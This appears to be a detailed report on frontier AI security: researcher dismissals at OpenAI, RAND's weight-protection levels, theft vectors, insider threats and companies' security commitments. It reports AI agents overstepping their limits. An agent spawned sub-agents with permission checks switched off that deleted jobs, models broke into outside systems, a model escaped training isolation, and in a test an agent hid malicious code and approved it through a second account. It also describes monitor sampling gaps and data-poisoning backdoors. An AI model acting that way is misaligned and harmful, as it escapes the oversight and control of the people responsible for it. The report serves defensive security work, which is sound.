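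On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, support open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers, and keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with such groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

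OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. Its research leaders said that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They agreed that the industry needs to keep models monitorable and promised to go ahead with embedded evaluators, but did not mention the written rules.

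### What is established and what is disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation. Korbak acknowledges using Signal with Greenblatt, and Wang acknowledges opening the executive's email. Korbak's job included talking to METR.

They disagree about whether any confidential information reached an outsider, and whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI calls its policies clear and says it had not approved Signal, while the letter describes staff developing policies "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. They also disagree about why OpenAI fired the staff. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not disclose the specific reasons. Korbak says he received nothing in writing.

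The public evidence fits more than one explanation. All three worked on subjects that were awkward for OpenAI, which makes retaliation plausible. But a company looking for a leak would also suspect employees whose messages to the suspected leaker had disappeared, and nobody can now use those messages to clear them.

Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. In 2024, for instance, the company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking, though he says the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board. This history justifies closer scrutiny of OpenAI but can't show what happened in 2026. The House Democrats asked the company what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal, and set a November 13 deadline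 for the answers.

SB 53 might help the researchers with only part of their case. Their warnings to managers could qualify for protection if the researchers had reasonable cause to believe that less monitorable models posed a catastrophic risk. If they could then show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would face the heavy burden of proof. The researchers' conversations with Greenblatt and METR probably would not qualify, because the law doesn't protect disclosures to outside experts.

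In the letter, the researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and METR was among the evaluators in the November pilots. The effect on employees is harder to see from outside. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties, and people with that fear are unlikely to confirm it in public.

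### Rules to settle before staff talk to evaluators

A company can prevent many such disputes by writing down who may talk to whom. That summer, Greenblatt worked for Redwood, analysed logs for METR and campaigned against opaque model designs. An employee with permission to discuss one subject with him could easily have assumed that it covered another. Written permission should therefore name the outsider, the project and the permission's expiry date.

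Embedded evaluators need broader permission, because they will miss a lot if managers must approve every conversation. Anthropic's default for METR, that employees share information unless it belongs to an excluded category such as model architecture, works better.

Employees need examples of what each exclusion means. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on its architecture, so a strict ban on discussing architecture could stop safety staff from raising the problem that worried Korbak and Balesni. A company could let them explain how a design affects monitoring without revealing how to build it. For borderline documents, it could appoint a reviewer who answers within two working days and keeps a copy of the approved version. If OpenAI had kept such a copy of Balesni's proposal, an investigator could quickly check whether it contained secrets.

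Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect conversations if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy evidence that could prove an employee innocent. A company should provide an encrypted service that keeps messages, and tell staff and evaluators to use it for all their shared work. For most conversations, a short log of who met, when, on what subject and with which documents would be enough. The evaluator should keep a copy, so neither side controls the only record.

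These rules should exempt an employee's contact with their own lawyer, a regulator or law enforcement, so that the company does not end up keeping a list of its whistleblowers. California law also prohibits policies that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report.

A company that suspects a leak may need to cut off someone's access at once, but it can usually give them the allegation in writing and time to answer before dismissing them. The letter describes rumours about a shared board-level memo that OpenAI never raised with the three. Because a phone can reveal protected conversations as well as leaks, the rules should also specify when investigators may ask to see an employee's personal phone, what they may read and whether the employee can refuse.

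The person who decides the penalty should not have been involved in earlier arguments with the employee about safety or evaluators' access. OpenAI says it is forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and a written scale of penalties would show employees what that means in practice. Someone who opens the wrong email and reports it immediately should not have to wonder whether they will lose their job.

OpenAI also says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is reasonable when it protects the employee, but employees can give up their privacy. A company could promise that whenever it dismisses someone who works on safety, that person can ask an outside lawyer to examine the full evidence and publish a conclusion that leaves out the secrets. OpenAI could still offer this to Wang, Korbak and Balesni.

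### What outsiders can do for an employee

A lawyer can help most before the employee discloses anything. The lawyer can work out whether SB 53 covers the employee's job, and help turn a spoken complaint into a dated, written report to someone the law recognises as a recipient. It should be the employee's own lawyer, because company lawyers represent the company. US trade-secret law gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected breach of the law. This immunity does not cover telling a journalist or researcher.

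Funders can pay for that advice and for living costs after a dismissal. Few people can risk as much money as Kokotajlo did. Funders should give the money through an independent organisation and never in return for documents, since paying for documents could make an honest employee look like a thief. Contractors and evaluators' staff may need this help most, because California's law protects them least.

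Evaluators have some bargaining power before they agree to work inside a company. They can ask it to promise not to penalise employees for authorised conversations, to tell them if it dismisses or reassigns one of their contacts, and to let them publish that fact. Evaluators should also explain their own obligations before an employee says anything sensitive. For example, an employee who knows that Apollo's team would have to involve OpenAI can go to a lawyer or regulator instead.

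Anyone offered confidential material by an employee should call a lawyer before opening, copying or forwarding it. They should tell the employee to get separate legal advice, and should not ask for more files or suggest where to find them. If the material has already arrived, they should keep it secure and not delete it until the lawyer advises them, because deleting it could look like destroying evidence. Model weights or instructions for a weapon would be dangerous in anyone's hands, so passing them to a second expert for an opinion could do more harm than the problem the employee wanted to expose. In an emergency, a lawyer can help the employee take the warning to the attorney general or a federal agency the same day, often without handing over the files.

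## Choosing how well to protect model weights

Staff can memorize many of a company's secrets and leave with them, but model weights are files far too large to memorize. A company can therefore protect its weights much more tightly than most of its other secrets, and it has good reason to.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitors. The model will still have its training to refuse dangerous requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove this safeguard and distribute the altered model widely.

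Theft also overrides the company's decisions about release. Managers may have held a model back because testers found it too dangerous, or offered it only to customers they had checked. The thief then decides who gets it, and the company can't recall the stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers towards caution.

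### Why weights come first

The best-known guide to the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. It gives two reasons for starting with weights. First, weights combine the results of everything a developer spent on computing, data and research, including a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Second, someone who steals them avoids those costs, and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal.

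Weights are also easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. They can fill terabytes, and few people need to read them directly. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public websites.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing models from Meta and Mistral that ended up online. The lack of known thefts is weak reassurance, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

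### Who might attack

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
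| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
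| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities |

The classes describe operations, so the same state could mount an OC4 attack on one company and an OC5 attack on another. Insiders usually have far less money and skill than criminal groups, but the two share a class because insiders start with access and cost about as much to defend against.

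These definitions date from 2024, and AI has since made skilled labour cheaper for attackers. The think tank IFP expects AI models to give increasing power to attackers with fewer resources. OpenAI's Astra can already hack well-protected systems largely on its own. It is therefore safer to treat the headcounts as amounts of skilled work, some of which software can now do. Ten criminals with good AI agents may belong in a higher class than ten criminals did in 2024.

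### How they could get in

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, or "attack vectors", in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw the vendor doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a backdoor in the encryption behind a login system |
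| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers, known as distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from a computer as it works |
| Physical access | 7 | Hiding a small device in a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment before the company buys it |
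| Human intelligence | 5 | Training a spy to become a strong job candidate |

Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Spies can recruit employees by hiding whom they work for and pretending to share the employees' ideals. For instance, they might pose as campaigners to someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast or that the company is too secretive. Safety staff with sincere worries are an obvious target. A trusted reporting channel inside the company therefore also improves security, because employees whose worries are heard there have less reason to confide in a stranger.

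Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, should probably stop attackers in the class with the same number, although RAND is much less confident about SL5. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

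| Level | Representative measures |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor authentication; a log of access to sensitive files; basic security training |
| SL2 | Weights stay on servers and off laptops; outside specialists try to break in; rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two people approve changes to sensitive code; an insider-threat programme |
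| SL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; processors shield the weights while using them; no one or two people can reach the machines without further approval |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; hardware and software only from the company itself or extremely reliable suppliers; protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |

The move from SL2 to SL3 changes daily work the most for many researchers. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, even trusted researchers can no longer read the weights freely. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 access the weights directly in an isolated room, and at most 20 copy them. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals would break these rules because they give the user full access.

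At SL4, the company stops relying on software to enforce its most important protections and builds them into hardware. RAND recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail.

A company should apply its chosen level to every copy of a model. If it trains a model in an SL4 data centre but researchers keep another copy at SL2, a thief will go after the researchers' copy.

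### How far to trust the estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. They scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 according to how likely a single operation of each class was to carry it out. For most vectors, they assumed the victim was an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. RAND combined their answers into rough averages, set aside claims that known attacks disproved, and revised the scores after workshops. It then generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

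A company can't work out from the scores how likely its weights are to be stolen. The scores cover individual steps, mostly against weak defences, whereas a real thief would have to combine several steps against stronger ones. The levels are also based on expert judgement rather than on trials in which attackers targeted companies at each level.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Averaging such opinions makes the experts seem more certain than they were.

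A defence that "likely" stops a single attack may not protect an especially attractive target for long, because attackers can try repeatedly. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If 100 independent operations each had a 2% chance of success against a company, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87%.

### The SL5 standard

In 2024, RAND did not think anyone could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, hosted by the US nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to make it possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft standard, came out as version 0.1 in March 2026 and sets out 43 controls in 10 families. Communications protection has the most, with 11, and supply-chain risk has nine. The other families cover access, configuration, device identification, physical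 protection, programme management, personnel, procurement and the integrity of systems and information.

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay keeps the original wording and adds values and guidance, so a company that already uses the catalogue can quickly see what is new. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, but each organisation chooses which actions. Under the overlay, AI companies should concentrate on operations involving their most sensitive models and the encryption keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, one of the two people must hold the company's highest internal clearance.

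Under the standard, a company does its sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and digitally signed. Each enclave stays in one building. Staff work in shielded, normally windowless rooms modelled on those US intelligence agencies use. At least two cleared people must be present at all times.

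The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (*Security*, 2025) described the aim as giving US companies that option within three years. A company that had prepared could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies can't add them quickly. Builders must plan the shielding before they put up the walls. Chip makers must include security features before they finalise a design, and current chips aren't secure enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a separate processor to help isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks. Companies also need time to create a vetting system, with five levels of clearance and new checks every 13 to 18 months.

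Because of this focus, a company could meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still be far from SL5. The draft leaves out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 needs, as well as measures specifically against misaligned models that try to copy themselves out. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question.

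### What a bandwidth cap can do

Both RAND and the SL5 standard use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the place where the company keeps its weights. The benefit is easy to calculate:

time to copy = size of the weights in bits ÷ outbound bits per second

A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, which a thief could copy in about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second. If hardware capped outbound traffic at 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take about 9.3 days, giving staff many more chances to notice the theft. Because the limit is in the hardware, it would hold even if the attacker had taken over the software. The capped connection could still easily carry ordinary text, at roughly 200,000 English words a second.

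But the extra time helps only if somebody notices the theft, and state-backed intruders often stay hidden for years. A 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry about 39 terabytes in a year. RAND therefore recommends a much lower limit at SL4, such as 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits a second. At SL5, RAND also allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network by any route, including on discs and paper.

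A thief may not need to copy all of a model's weights. Models often still work fairly well with each weight compressed to four bits, and part of a model might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises companies to assume that a useful copy can be at least ten times smaller than the original.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if 100 gigabytes is enough |
|---|---|---|
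| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 2 years |

The cap has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits, or a thief can use several at once. Even then, it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and it does little to protect small secrets, such as a new training technique, which could fit in an email. A competitor can still train an imitation on the model's normal answers, and an intruder can still sabotage the model or misuse it on the company's own machines. The cap would also fail if small models became as dangerous as today's large ones.

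RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought companies could adopt them with little disruption, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. The harm depends on what a company is doing. A chatbot's answers are tiny compared with its weights, but training one model across several sites involves sending huge amounts of data between them. Under the SL5 standard, staff would have to move that data on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may not be feasible.

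### Choosing a level

RAND's scale helps a company estimate what it would take to stop a given attacker, but it doesn't determine which attackers the company should stop. That depends on how dangerous the model is, who is likely to want it, how long the protections take to build, and what they cost.

The company should judge the danger by what a thief could do after removing the safeguards, so tests of the model without them are more useful than tests of the finished product. It should also compare the model with those anyone can download. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known frontier models from China have open weights. If one of them could do the same harm, a theft would cost the company money but add little danger for the public. Securing the weights therefore protects the public only until open models catch up. Until the company has tested a potentially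 dangerous model, it can apply strong protection by default.

The likely attacker depends on who could profit from the model. Every company has insiders, and SL2 isn't designed to stop them, so it is hard to justify for a model whose theft would endanger the public. States have more reason to steal a model that is very good at hacking or AI research.

Construction takes so long that a company has to choose a security level for the models it expects to have when the building opens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next. But a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years should start on the slowest parts of the higher levels immediately.

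Besides construction, stronger security requires more staff and slows the company's work. At SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, and at SL4 it recommends about 100 people. In an SL5 enclave, researchers can't write and run code interactively, because the company must test and sign all code first. This would slow safety research as well as product work, since people who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without slowing development. They can probably do that at the lower levels, but SL4 and SL5 would slow development significantly.

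RAND doesn't match its levels to particular abilities, but its attacker classes suggest some reasonable minimums.

| What the model could do without safeguards | Main threat | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| No more harm than models anyone can download | Loss of trade secrets | SL2 |
| Help criminals do serious harm | Criminal groups and insiders | SL3 |
| Carry out major cyberattacks on its own | Routine operations by states | SL4 |
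| Do most AI research on its own | A state's top-priority operation | SL5 |

Astra's hacking ability puts it in the SL4 row. Models in the SL5 row may not be far off. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and they don't hope to have SL5 ready before then. A company whose model needs SL5 before it is ready would have to delay the model or knowingly run it with too little protection. The company should decide which in advance, while it has less money at stake.

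A company can choose a different level for its research ideas, which are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights but only level 2 on its ideas.

### Is state-proof security worth pursuing?

Supporters of SL5 worry about both hostile states and the models themselves. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the task force's co-leader, presents strong security as a way to keep unsafe models from spreading and to contain them while researchers work on alignment. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a theft could wipe out years of technological lead and intensify the race between countries. A developer that expects rivals to steal its work also has less reason to slow down for safety, because it can't count on keeping its lead.

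Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to develop the hardware, software, facilities and vetting that SL5 requires, so that the government and companies can adopt it if they come to need it. This is easier to defend than demanding that every company adopt SL5 now. Preparing costs money, but a company that hasn't prepared can't adopt SL5 at the last minute.

Sceptics doubt that anyone can keep out a determined superpower. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which took security seriously. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would defeat most top-priority operations. RAND expects companies to need help from national security agencies, partly because private employers can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available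 tools can't reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

Models that the public uses are also hard to protect. RAND did not think a company could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. The SL5 standard avoids this difficulty by covering only training, research and internal use, so even a perfect SL5 network would not protect a copy of the same weights on the servers that customers use.

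These doubts are a strong reason not to promise that weights are safe from every state, but a much weaker reason not to work on protecting them, because most of the measures also make theft harder for criminals, insiders and states with smaller budgets. It would be far better if only two or three governments could steal a model, and only by making it a top priority, than if dozens of groups could.

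Strict secrecy could also concentrate power. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few tens of people. Such limits can exclude evaluators and employees who might object, as well as spies. The SL5 standard is mainly for a company whose most valuable model works on the company's own research, so outsiders might not know what the model could do or what managers were using it for. If staff needed government clearances, officials could also influence who works on the most powerful systems.

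Some SL5 measures limit the power of insiders. If two people must approve every copy, a chief executive can't secretly take one. But this works only if the second person can safely refuse. The company can also let people learn about the model without giving them access to the weights. Evaluators can run tests inside an enclave and take out their results without being able to copy the weights, and directors can read the findings without entering the building.

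Outsiders need to secure such access early. Under the SL5 standard, an evaluator without the highest clearance must have an escort in the protected rooms at all times. Before construction starts, a board or a government customer could ask the company to clear several evaluators to the highest level, give them a workspace in those rooms, and let someone who doesn't report to the chief executive approve or refuse copies of the weights.

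## Raising a company's security and checking that it holds

Once a company has chosen a security level, it has to change systems that its researchers already rely on. The order of these changes matters because some controls depend on others. For example, a rule that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights protects only the weights that the security team knows about, so the company should locate all its weights first.

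### Finding the copies and closing the exits

The security team starts by listing every copy of the weights, including saved checkpoints, backups, compressed versions and the copies on servers that answer customers. The list can be long. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, and runs versions for US government users on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Each copy needs an owner and a deletion date, so researchers can no longer keep old checkpoints in case they need them. The copies without an owner or a deletion date are usually ones that somebody made for a week's experiment and then forgot.

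The company then cuts the number of people and machines that can reach the remaining copies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that document by the security blog rud.is, lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, most of which belong to this step. For example, staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and machines run only approved programs. Under such rules, researchers can't install a new tool and try it the same afternoon.

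Permissions accumulate as people change projects, so each one should expire unless a manager renews it. For example, an expiry date might have ended Jasmine Wang's access to an executive's email at OpenAI.

The company requires a second person to approve the most sensitive actions, such as copying the weights. This slows researchers down, especially at night or near a deadline, which is also when colleagues are most likely to approve a request without reading it. An attacker may also fake the second approval. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to vouch for the change. A company can make this much harder by tying each approval to a physical security key that a different person holds.

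Limits on outbound traffic come next, because the security team must first know which systems need to send data. The limits slow transfers of large files between sites, so researchers will ask for exceptions. If a company caps traffic at 10 megabits a second but raises the cap to one gigabit a second for a weekend to move a dataset, as much data could leave in those 48 hours as in 200 days under the normal cap. An exception should therefore cover one transfer to one destination and end automatically.

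### Suppliers and insiders

A company's own controls may not cover its suppliers. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. According to rud.is, they could access models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not access any model weights or customer data.

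In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after a fault in another company's test environment gave them access to the internet. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found the incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office.

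In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Even if Anthropic's account is right, a company's security plan should cover its business systems, because salary records and internal messages could help a spy choose whom to bribe or impersonate.

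A company can limit the damage done through any one supplier by giving each supplier separate credentials that expire and give access only to the models the job requires. The drawbacks are that researchers have fewer outside tools to choose from and new contractors take longer to start.

Insiders already have credentials, so the company has to watch how they use them. According to US prosecutors, Google engineer Linwei Ding spent about a year from May 2022 copying confidential files into a notes app on a company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. The case did not involve model weights. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. Documents like these are small enough to pass under almost any bandwidth cap, so Google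 could have caught the theft only by checking what was leaving its network and where it was going.

On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, the engineer was trying to record conversations, which the controls on weights would not protect.

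Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. Such a system takes away some of the staff's privacy, and it should leave out their contact with lawyers and regulators.

### Hired attackers and repairs

A company can test its security controls by paying specialists to break them. The testers need a concrete goal, such as copying a harmless file as large as the model weights out of the company's systems. They should start from positions a real attacker might hold, such as a contractor's account or a researcher's stolen laptop. Few staff should know the date of the test. Researchers may lose some working time if the testers disrupt a shared system.

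Each flaw the testers find needs an owner and a deadline, and the same testers should retry the attack after the repair. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. The site rud.is reports that Anthropic had patched some of them by August.

*AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for top-tier security testing second for cost-effectiveness among all its priorities. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and they disclosed that the recommendation could enlarge its market. The recommendation is still reasonable, since a company that writes its own test can easily make it too lenient.

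### AI agents as insiders

AI agents hold credentials and work inside the company's systems like employees, but they can act much faster and start further agents. At Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many computing jobs, which is how staff discovered the problem.

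Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. More than one exception contributed to the incident. The company had exempted one employee from logging and monitoring, and nobody had removed an old instruction to skip permission checks. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely block the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters.

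Partial monitoring can miss harmful actions. One of Anthropic's two internal monitors reads 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. If an agent took ten harmful actions and the monitor sampled each independently, it would have about a 94% chance of reading at least one at the 25% rate, but only a 2% chance at the 0.2% rate. Anthropic's other monitor covers more traffic but reads only what the model wrote, without the prompt.

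AI agents should have their own identities, with fewer permissions than the employees who start them. They should not be able to approve their own requests, switch off logging or grant permissions they don't have. With these restrictions, an agent left to work overnight will sometimes stop and wait for a person, so researchers lose some of the benefit of running it unattended.

An agent or an intruder can also do serious harm without stealing anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish theft from tampering, in which an attacker secretly changes how a model behaves. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. A cap on outbound traffic doesn't prevent this attack, because the harmful data is coming in. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, logs that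 nobody can alter, and checks on training data and finished models.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. The check could expose someone who swapped the model after training, but not someone who corrupted the training data.

Training runs need their own containment, because the model is changing and nobody has fully tested it yet. OpenAI decided to train frontier models without live internet access, which removes the most obvious way for a model to escape. A developer can instead supply stored web pages and software packages that its staff have checked. Researchers then can't use tasks that depend on live websites, and have to wait for staff to approve each new package.

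The isolation depends on the security of the services around it. The OpenAI model that gained internet access in September 2026 got out through an address-lookup system, a route staff could easily overlook. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment. People should test it too, because a model that had learned to look for exits might not report all the ones it found.

### What the companies have promised

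Anthropic's main security commitment is AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a set of protections against misuse and the theft of model weights. The company adopted it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, as a precaution against increasingly dangerous models, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The security half is meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in an attack. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. The public report withholds caveats about six of the ten controls that protect the weights, and does not identify which six.

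Naming the excluded attackers is more honest than promising "strong security", and many of the controls would slow those attackers down anyway. But Anthropic has weakened the commitment over time. Its original 2023 policy aimed to make theft expensive even for states. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made the standard easier to meet by excluding more insiders, and it took effect eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and needed to meet that standard.

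GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in February 2026, Anthropic made some of its strictest measures depend on other companies doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now recommends security close to SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace the rare experts needed for new biological weapons, or automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons threshold, and ambitious security projects and closer monitoring for automated research.

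Anthropic could also have a model that needs SL4, by its own recommendation, before it has finished more basic security work. It thinks its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it has given itself until July 2027 to complete a "strong majority" of its planned security improvements. It also postponed an analysis of isolated networks from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on those improvements, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity isolation would lose, but had done little on the matching physical security.

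Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, so Google's recommendation for a model that could help build weapons would not be enough to stop an employee like Ding.

xAI said in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated attacker who wasn't working for a state. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the controls that highly capable models need, but doesn't specify which attackers they should stop. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In 2025 Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which let it reject a measure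 because of the cost.

### How other industries check security

Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word that they keep these promises. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, looked at how American industries with dangerous facilities or sensitive data enforce security rules. The study counts seven sets of rules but lists eight, covering nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services and two kinds of government contractor. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI developers at the time.

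Letting organizations assess their own security worked badly. American health regulators at first relied on self-assessment to protect patient records, then found widespread violations when they began auditing. The Defense Department let contractors assess their own security until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

Outside checks fail when the regulator lacks staff or current rules. The health rules cover more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. In the chemical industry, the government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the security rules expired in 2023. Nuclear regulators make better use of limited staff by requiring plants to report security events and sending inspectors where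 problems are serious or keep recurring.

Detailed rules are easier to check, but companies may follow them mechanically and stop thinking about security. Rules that specify only the outcome let companies use better methods, but an inspector then has to judge whether each company's plan is good enough. Mitch and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A developer could face exact rules on who can access the model weights and looser ones on how to detect a disloyal employee.

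They set out four options for AI.

| Approach | Who would have to comply | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
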